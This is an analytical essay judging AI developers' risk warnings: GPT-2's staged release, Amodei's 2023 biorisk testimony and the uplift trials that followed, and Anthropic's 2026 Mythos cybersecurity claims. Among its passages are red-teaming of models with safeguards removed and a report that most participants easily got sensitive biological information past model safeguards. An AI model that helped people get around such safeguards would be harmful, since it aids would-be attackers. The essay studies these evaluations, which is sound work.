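The closest thing to a misuse test in the post was a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained further on Amazon reviews to write reviews matching a chosen star rating. This tested the model's capability, but not whether shoppers would believe the reviews or whether a lack of text was limiting people who sell fake ones. For the other misuses, OpenAI relied on its own judgement and on an analogy with fake images, audio and video.

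In a retrospective in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) conceded that OpenAI hadn't done enough experiments to justify listing each misuse, and had done none on impersonation. He contrasted this with a study comparing real and synthetic news articles, but OpenAI reported that study only in August 2019, so it can't support a warning given in February. OpenAI could have run a similar study before the announcement. Showing articles to a few hundred readers was an established and cheap method, and a poor result would have weakened the warning about fake news.

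### The argument at the time

That month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without rigorously assessing them, and had made it hard for independent researchers to do their own assessment. The EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model, but took no position on whether withholding it from everyone else was right.

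EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. Security researchers who find a flaw keep it secret until the software's maker has fixed it, then publish. With fake news there was no software maker to fix the problem, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF further argued that no delay could reduce the danger, because powerful institutions would soon reproduce the model. But a delay could help if people used the time to study the model or build ways of detecting its output.

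Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, joked that every new human could also generate fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. His question was about marginal risk, and OpenAI didn't answer it in its post.

The most balanced response came the day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of copying the model. Renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Copying it with about $20,000 of equipment would take ten months. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, therefore expected that withholding the model would give people at least a couple of months to prepare.

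But the delay would restrict the likely victims of misuse more than the attackers. Howard thought the most likely serious attacker was a foreign government trying to influence an election, and such a government could easily spend $100,000. The people it targeted would need the same technology to identify its messages, and many of them couldn't afford it. He was sure somebody would misuse the technology, but he wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

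Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He was most worried about astroturfing, in which a company or government fakes grassroots support. When someone flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake comments against net neutrality, the nearly identical wording revealed that they were fake. GPT-2 could word every comment differently. Comments are also short, so the model's tendency to become incoherent over a whole page wouldn't matter much, and Zelikman thought fake news articles had never needed to be coherent.

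Zelikman conceded that the governments and large companies with the most to gain could build their own version, and that GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet". He thought its release was a good chance to practise making such decisions before more dangerous models arrived.

Howard and Zelikman both thought rich organisations could get around the restriction. It had a better chance of stopping spammers and small-time fraudsters, who had less money and skill, but OpenAI hadn't explained which attackers it expected to stop.

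### The staged release

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University ran a survey to score the credibility of GPT-2's text.

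| 2019 | Size of the version released (parameters) | Credibility of its text, out of 10 | Main reasons for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported | OpenAI wanted researchers to be able to experiment. |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many groups could already train a similar model, and the risk seemed much lower than with the full version. |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | OpenAI had found useful applications and no attempts at misuse. |
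| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. |

Outside researchers had no access to the larger versions until May, when OpenAI began sharing them with selected partners. That month it also published a large collection of GPT-2's output so that others could work on detecting text generated by the model.

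The Cornell team, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, first tested whether people believed GPT-2's news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles to imitate how a disinformation campaign would probably work. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-2 could help a propagandist, but it doesn't show how well the model would do without a person selecting its articles.

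In the survey behind the table, the credibility scores of the two largest versions differed by only 0.19 points. If, say, 200 people rated each model and their scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.3 to 0.7. A large jump in credibility would then be unlikely, and OpenAI could reasonably count the result in favor of release. But the survey didn't measure whether the articles changed readers' minds, which believable articles don't necessarily do.

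OpenAI also built a program to detect GPT-2's writing, which caught about 95% of text from the largest version. The lab judged this too low for the program to be used on its own, and had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones, so 84% of the posts it flags will be human-written.

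Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Detection programs weren't very accurate on this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that they wanted to or that their existing propagandists were too slow.

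By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. None had yet published a copy of the full version. Later that month, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had made an open-source version of GPT-2.

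OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2. By November it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no instances of misuse and no code or instructions for it. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat, so its failure to find misuse was only weak evidence that none had occurred. The search also couldn't test the warning about the full model, because until November OpenAI had publicly released only smaller versions.

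### What GPT-2's successors did

Clark wrote in 2024 that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. The harms had arrived more slowly than OpenAI expected and, he thought, had been less significant so far. Probably the most disruptive use of language models, filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, was not on the list.

He thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by imagining an attacker as skilled and well funded as itself. Few such attackers exist, and the more annoying and disruptive uses spread only once products like ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. OpenAI might have caught this mistake by taking Kapoor and colleagues' first step, which is to name who would misuse the model and with what resources.

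Clark's account is useful because he was criticising his own work, but he was recalling events from five years earlier. He said OpenAI had seen the harms as "imminent", a word that doesn't appear in the 2019 post. The team may have privately believed this, or he may have misremembered how confident they were.

Later models are also much more persuasive. In *Import AI 414* (2025), Clark described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at leading others towards both correct and incorrect answers. This strengthens the case for worrying about AI-written disinformation, since a propagandist could use the same skill. But the experiment wasn't a real influence campaign, and its result can't be applied to GPT-2, which often needed several attempts to produce one good passage.

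GPT-2's contribution to later harm would be hard to isolate even with perfect records. Clark roughly calculated that training a similar model cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 by 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the later figure at about $20 and pointed out that much larger models were openly available by 2024. By then, spammers could easily afford to train their own GPT-2 but had little reason to. AI-written spam or propaganda from 2025 or 2026 is therefore poor evidence about the model OpenAI withheld in 2019.

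### Verdicts on the four parts

The capability claim was justified. OpenAI had test results showing a clear improvement, and it published samples and disclosed roughly how often the model failed. The strongest objection is that staff chose the samples and decided that the writing felt close to human without asking outside readers. That is a fair criticism of "close to human quality", but not of the broader claim that GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models. Some researchers complained that GPT-2 was just a larger version of an existing model. Howard and Zelikman both accepted this description, but thought what a model could do mattered more than whether its design was new.

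The misuse forecast was justified only as a statement of what was possible. GPT-2 could write passable fake news and reviews, and dishonest people had obvious uses for both. But OpenAI lacked the evidence to predict that GPT-2 itself would cause serious harm soon. Its defenders can reply that all four misuses eventually happened, and that OpenAI saw them coming when many researchers were making jokes. OpenAI deserves credit for identifying the right dangers, but the later cases mostly involved much stronger models and can't replace experiments that it hadn't done in 2019.

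OpenAI's wording mildly overstated the danger. Most of the sentences were careful, but OpenAI didn't tell readers that it hadn't tested whether GPT-2 made any of the listed misuses easier. This omission mattered because withholding the model made the danger look better established than it was. OpenAI did publish its doubts and the model's failures, and it can't be responsible for every headline, but it could have added one sentence near the top to tell journalists that the danger was untested.

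Withholding the full model at first was reasonable, mainly because OpenAI could learn from the delay. It could release the model later but couldn't take it back once released, and it used the time to commission studies. The delay was doubtful as a way to prevent harm. Suppose it cost researchers $1 million in lost work and prevented only a tenth of the harm from misuse, because others could copy the model. Even if serious misuse had a 5% chance, the delay would pay for itself only if that misuse would cause more than $200 million in losses, and nobody had evidence of a loss that large.

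The delay also gave other labs an example. Lawfare credited OpenAI with starting a much-needed discussion and noted that the developers of GROVER, a similar model, had also held back their largest version. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reported that some researchers still recommended staged release, although it doesn't always work. For example, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

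The best case against the decision is that it may have backfired. Clark suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because some of those who copied it wanted to prove the lab wrong. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since the best tools for identifying GPT-2's text were models like GPT-2. Clark's suspicion is hard to test, and researchers could do some detection work with the samples OpenAI published. But OpenAI could have met much of Cohen's objection by giving qualified researchers the full model in February, as EFF asked.

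The case for waiting also weakened with time. By August, several groups had their own versions, so OpenAI had much less to protect. In November, it acknowledged that others had since released larger models, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. That may have been worth doing, but it is a different reason from preventing misuse.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the decision as unusually cautious and attributed it to an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in one sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weaker systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 post and was later a policy lead at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the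 company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

The documents from 2019 give each side some support. In its February post, OpenAI justified the decision by the risk of misuse and didn't mention a sudden leap to AGI, which fits Brundage's complaint. But in August 2019, Clark told MIT Technology Review that anyone who built AGI would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one, so practice was at least part of the purpose. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned that it would be dangerous to conclude that OpenAI had looked silly without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. He quoted the company's post as calling the caution "disproportionate", but the word is now "outsized", so OpenAI seems to have softened its criticism of its earlier caution.

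## Warnings about AI and biological weapons since 2023

On July 25, 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. This warning was much graver than the one about GPT-2, which he had helped to write. Large-scale biological attacks are too rare for anyone to judge his warning by waiting for one, so the best evidence comes from uplift trials that compare people using AI with people using only the internet.

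### What Amodei told the Senate

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked senators to concentrate on dangers two to three years away, especially in biology. He said that using biology to cause harm takes some knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had studied whether AI could supply this knowledge and found that the models of the time could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei wrote that "a straightforward extrapolation" to the models of two to three years later suggested "a substantial risk" that, without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations", AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". This could greatly widen the range of people with the technical ability to mount a large attack.

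Amodei's warning had a deadline, between July 2025 and July 2026, and applied only if guardrails weren't put in place. He was warning about what AI would be able to do and didn't predict that anyone would attack. But "substantial risk" suggests a probability without giving one, the same fault Sherman Kent found in "serious possibility". The spoken warning was also stronger. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a version that goes straight from the missing pieces to "many more actors" carrying out attacks, with no mention of guardrails.

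One of the two kinds of evidence Amodei cited was the pace of AI progress, which he estimated by multiplying the growth rates of chip numbers, chip speed and software efficiency. His figures imply that AI systems were becoming roughly six to twenty times more powerful each year. That was a good reason to expect better models, but it couldn't show which biological problems they would solve.

His other evidence was a six-month study with biosecurity experts, which he described only in outline. He offered senators a private briefing and said that all the officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results disquieting. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, a blog post from about the same time, gives more detail. The experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of a model that lacked its usual safeguards. The model sometimes answered at an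 expert level, though not often in most areas, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought such models could help a malicious person more than the internet alone, and called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

Further down, the post lists comparing a model with a search engine as a future experiment. Anthropic had therefore claimed an advantage over the internet without measuring it. OpenAI pointed out this gap six months later in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Several studies and Anthropic's statements had shown that large language models (LLMs) could provide dangerous information, but OpenAI said it still wasn't clear whether they made that information any easier to get. Kapoor and colleagues, who devised the marginal-risk framework, made a similar complaint the following month about a study of pandemic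 viruses.

### Why waiting can't test the warning

Large biological attacks were rare long before chatbots existed. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found that 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded in a database over fifty years were biological (about 0.017%). Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each.

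A few more years without a catastrophe would add little evidence about whether the warnings were right, because even alarmed experts think the yearly risk is small. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

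Suppose an evaluator thinks the two figures are equally likely to be correct today. The chance of three years without such an epidemic is 99.1% at the lower risk and 95.6% at the higher one. Three years without one would therefore reduce the evaluator's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 49%. It would take about 250 such years to cut the odds of the higher figure to a twentieth of their starting value.

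### The first trials

In January 2024, OpenAI could cite only one study that compared access to a language model with access to the internet alone. In that study, Mouton and colleagues had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers in four invented scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. Experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

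The teams with a model averaged 3.30, and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not yet help plan a biological attack, and none of the plans was good enough to work.

With only twelve teams, though, the result is imprecise. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, so the models could have made plans somewhat better or somewhat worse. Differences between the teams probably mattered more. An extra team of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards scored highest, but mostly because they read published research carefully. One of the two models also refused many of the teams' questions. Amodei had warned about models without guardrails, so the study didn't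 quite test his claim.

OpenAI's trial, published the same month, had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists assigned GPT-4 got a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, and the experts who graded the answers didn't know who had used the model.

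On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It described the effect overall as "at most a mild uplift".

OpenAI also argued that significance tests are a poor fit for this problem, because they guard against false alarms and a developer looking for a catastrophic danger should worry more about missing it. This is Rudner's point about the stakes, and it is a good reason to take a gain of 0.88 seriously. It doesn't show that the gain was dangerous, and OpenAI admitted that nobody knew how large a gain would have to be to pose a danger. Its staff had also been surprised by how much dangerous material was already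 online, and they suspected that a lack of laboratory access and skill held most would-be attackers back.

Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the RAND and OpenAI findings "should not be considered conclusive", given the limits of both experiments. The findings are evidence that the models of 2023 did not give attackers a great deal of help, but Amodei had not claimed that they did. They are much weaker evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026, which were the subject of his forecast. Anthropic could nevertheless have made the missing comparison, since RAND made one with models from the summer in which he testified.

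### Anthropic's trials and the ASL-3 decision

By 2025 Anthropic was running such comparisons itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

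People who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The groups were small, so the margin of error is wide. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the gap between two groups of ten would be uncertain by about 19 points in either direction. The Stack also quotes Anthropic's safety report as saying that both Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

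Anthropic had also run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted fairly basic tasks. Those with Claude did not do visibly better than those without it, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people thought, but acknowledged that the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. For example, separate programs monitor conversations and block a narrow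 range of dangerous answers.

Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection. Under its policy, a model gets the stricter safeguards if it reaches the danger threshold or if the company hasn't yet shown that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had shown that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold, but said it could no longer rule out the danger for Opus 4.

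OpenAI soon took a similar step. Its highest biological warning level concerning novices at the time, "High", meant that a model could meaningfully help them create a known biological threat. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach this level. The following month, OpenAI applied the classification to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had already said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. That position is clearly right if the wait would last centuries.

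### What "cannot rule out" requires

When a developer says it can't rule out a danger, it is making a modest claim, which may be true only because the developer didn't test for the danger or ran too small a trial. Suppose ten novices attempt a dangerous task with a model's help and all fail. Their true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

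Showing that a model lacks the necessary knowledge is an easier way to rule out the danger. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that a poor score on a biology test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Once models began to beat experts on most of the public tests, developers lost their easiest way to rule out the danger. That alone could explain why Anthropic ruled it out for one model but couldn't for the next, even if neither would have helped an attacker much.

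For "cannot rule out" to mean something, the developer should say in advance what test result would rule the danger out, and then run the test properly. Outsiders could then show the statement was wrong if the developer's own results had met that standard.

Anthropic said it could not rule out one level of danger, but it did rule out the next, which includes helping experts to develop new kinds of biological weapon. Its safety report on the Claude 4 models describes six computer-based biology tests for that higher level, and the models scored clearly below the bar on four of them. An outside expert who spent two days questioning Opus 4 also thought it was unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree. Another test had no clear passing score, so Anthropic treated a result close to the previous model's as weak evidence of safety. It recognized that this method could miss a series of small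 increases that together cross an important threshold.

Outsiders had more trouble judging the trial of weapons plans. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet-only group's score of 25%, or 125%. If scores stopped at 100%, no group could have reached that threshold. Anthropic hadn't published the range of scores or the grading rubric, so readers couldn't tell what result would have changed its decision. Keeping the rubric secret may protect dangerous information, but publishing the maximum score would not have helped an attacker.

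Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' tests and concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and couldn't rule it out. This verdict is reasonable because the safeguards covered a narrow range of topics and required only a moderate amount of extra computing. They could therefore be worth having even if the probability of danger was far too low to justify announcing that Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic also said that it might remove the safeguards if further tests put the model below the threshold.

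That promise matters more as time passes. In July 2026, Anthropic said it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as able to help with existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not with new ones, and kept the ASL-3 protections. Treating a model as dangerous is still a precaution, and a developer that does so for years should tell the public what evidence would make it stop. If no result could, "we cannot rule it out" is no longer a finding about any particular model.

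### The laboratory trial of 2026

The trials of written plans did not test laboratory work, where OpenAI suspected that most attackers would get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention charity, funded a much larger experiment that did. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that stood in for parts of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

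The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or made it more than two and a half times as high.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. A null result therefore had a 64% chance if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if AI had no effect. An evaluator who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting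 a tripling of the odds, so the same calculation, comparing a tripling with no effect, gives about 22%.

Other results suggest AI helped a little. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On one, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices several times better at this kind of work.

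Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might use the models better and spend much longer than eight weeks. But the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

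### Why written tests don't confirm the danger

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, gave a very different impression. In the study, 57 novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on paper or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI outscored the experts.

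Both studies used models from about the same time, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Their participants and tasks differed, so the figures of 4.16 and 1.4 aren't directly comparable, but anyone who had seen only the written results would have expected a much higher figure from the laboratory. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI, published an account by one of the people behind the laboratory trial, who recalls that o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial was meant to find out whether a novice could use that ability.

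Part of the explanation is that an expert who writes a test question describes the problem in the right technical terms and includes the details that matter. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, and recognize a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and people with AI requested the right ones about as often as people without it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so even on written tests people weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

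Success on written tasks therefore supports a claim about what models know, but it doesn't establish that more people could carry out an attack. The laboratory trial included only novices, so its result may not apply to trained biologists, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and might gain more from its help. The biologists in OpenAI's trial did gain more than the students, but they also had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, so the reason is unclear. Hong and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that researchers still know too little about how test scores translate into laboratory performance.

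### What forecasters expected

Before the laboratory results came out, it was not obvious that a chatbot can't teach laboratory work, though it may seem so now. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey taken before the results were known. It asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) what percentage of novices would complete the core tasks. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

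The forecasters had also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. These estimates covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%.

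These are only judgements, but they suggest how much weight to give the trial. The forecasters treated a surprising null result as a reason to worry somewhat less, and said in advance what would make them worry more. They also expected the success rate with AI to rise slowly, to 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030.

### Judging the 2023 forecast

The three years covered by Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026, and no large-scale AI-assisted biological attack had come to light by then. This is very weak evidence against the forecast, because he predicted a capability rather than an attack, and three years without an attack were likely even if he was right.

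He had described the missing pieces as specialized knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks. If that is what he meant, his forecast did well. By 2025, models were beating specialists on hard questions about laboratory work, and novices who used them could beat experts on some written tests. It is still unclear whether models could supply *all* the missing knowledge, because their plans and advice contained serious errors.

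His further claim, that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to mount an attack, has much weaker support. The laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for novices. But it took place at the start of his two-to-three-year window, so it can't show what people could have done with the stronger models of July 2026.

Amodei's warning was about models without guardrails. Companies did add safeguards, so the lack of attacks is little evidence of what would have happened without them. But the warning can still be partly assessed, because both Anthropic and Hong and colleagues tested models with safeguards removed or switched off. The safeguards also may not have been very strong. Almost 90% of the participants whom Zhang and colleagues asked reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from models that still had them.

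On the evidence of July 2023, Amodei was justified in saying that models could already supply some dangerous knowledge, though unreliably, that they would probably improve fast, and that the danger was plausible. He overstated his case when he called the rest "a straightforward extrapolation", because he was extrapolating from what a model could tell an expert, which Anthropic had measured, to what many more people would be able to do. The company hadn't compared the model with a search engine or tested anyone in a laboratory, and his testimony didn't mention this. He could safely have told the senators that the comparison was still to be done, since Anthropic's blog post disclosed it, even if other details were too sensitive to publish.

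His requests to Congress could be justified with less certainty. He wanted developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and he wanted the government to fund research into better tests, which would have produced the evidence his warning lacked. He also told senators that strict testing standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. Six months of unpublished interviews with a chatbot were not enough to justify a long slowdown, which would have far greater drawbacks than a testing program.

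## Anthropic's Claude Mythos warning of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to offer it to the general public. According to the company, the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the makers of important software needed time to use it for repairs before other people got anything similar. This warning is easier to check than the one about biological weapons, because outsiders tested the model within weeks and criminals attack computers every day. But the evidence is still coming in, and people who judged the warning in different months knew about different events.

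### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), contains a capability claim, a misuse forecast and a release decision. It claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), and that Mythos Preview was a large advance in both skills. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

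The misuse forecast was vaguer, with no probability or deadline. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely, and wrote that the fallout "could be severe". It warned that without safeguards, cyberattacks could become "much more frequent and destructive". The forecast covered AI models in general, so attacks using another company's model can count as evidence for it.

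Six weeks later, Anthropic's researchers made a forecast that is much easier to check. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they expected "Mythos-level models" to become widely available in six to twelve months, or between November 22, 2026 and May 22, 2027. Anyone checking the forecast should decide before the second date whether a public model that refuses hacking requests counts.

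Anthropic released the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. It said it eventually wanted everyone to have models this capable, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

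Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's post about GPT-2 contains the phrase "too dangerous to release". Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) attributes that judgement to Anthropic in a photo caption. The paraphrase is fairer than it was in 2019, since Anthropic did withhold the model because of what people might do with it. But it omits the condition about safeguards, which makes any later release look like a change of mind.

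Some supporters claimed much more than the company did. In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, explaining that a model may find serious flaws in every major system without being able to combine enough of them to break in. Wiblin's overstatement shouldn't count against Anthropic.

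### What Anthropic knew on the day

Anthropic's best evidence was a comparison with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed in a later version. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the researchers reran the experiment. One security researcher objected that the test had switched off some of the browser's usual protections. That limits what the result shows about attacks on an ordinary user's browser, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two models.

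The claim about "thousands" of serious flaws had weaker support. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these to the rest, and admitted that they couldn't be certain how severe the others were. Anthropic was also sending the reports that looked most severe to reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been typical. On the main announcement page, which far more people read, the company stated the thousands as fact. This is a mild case of the first sign on the list, confidence beyond the evidence, and a clause saying that the figure was an extrapolation would have fixed it.

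Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing them would have helped attackers, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They instead published cryptographic hashes of the unreleased documents. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it lets anyone who later sees the document confirm that nobody has altered it. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which meant by August 20 for flaws reported on the day of the announcement. The hashes make it hard for the company to invent evidence afterwards, but they can't show whether it chose its best examples.

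Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a working exploit. This is an anecdote rather than an uplift trial, because nobody gave a second group of engineers the older model or ordinary hacking tools for comparison. Engineers at an AI company also know much more about computers than most people newly recruited by criminals.

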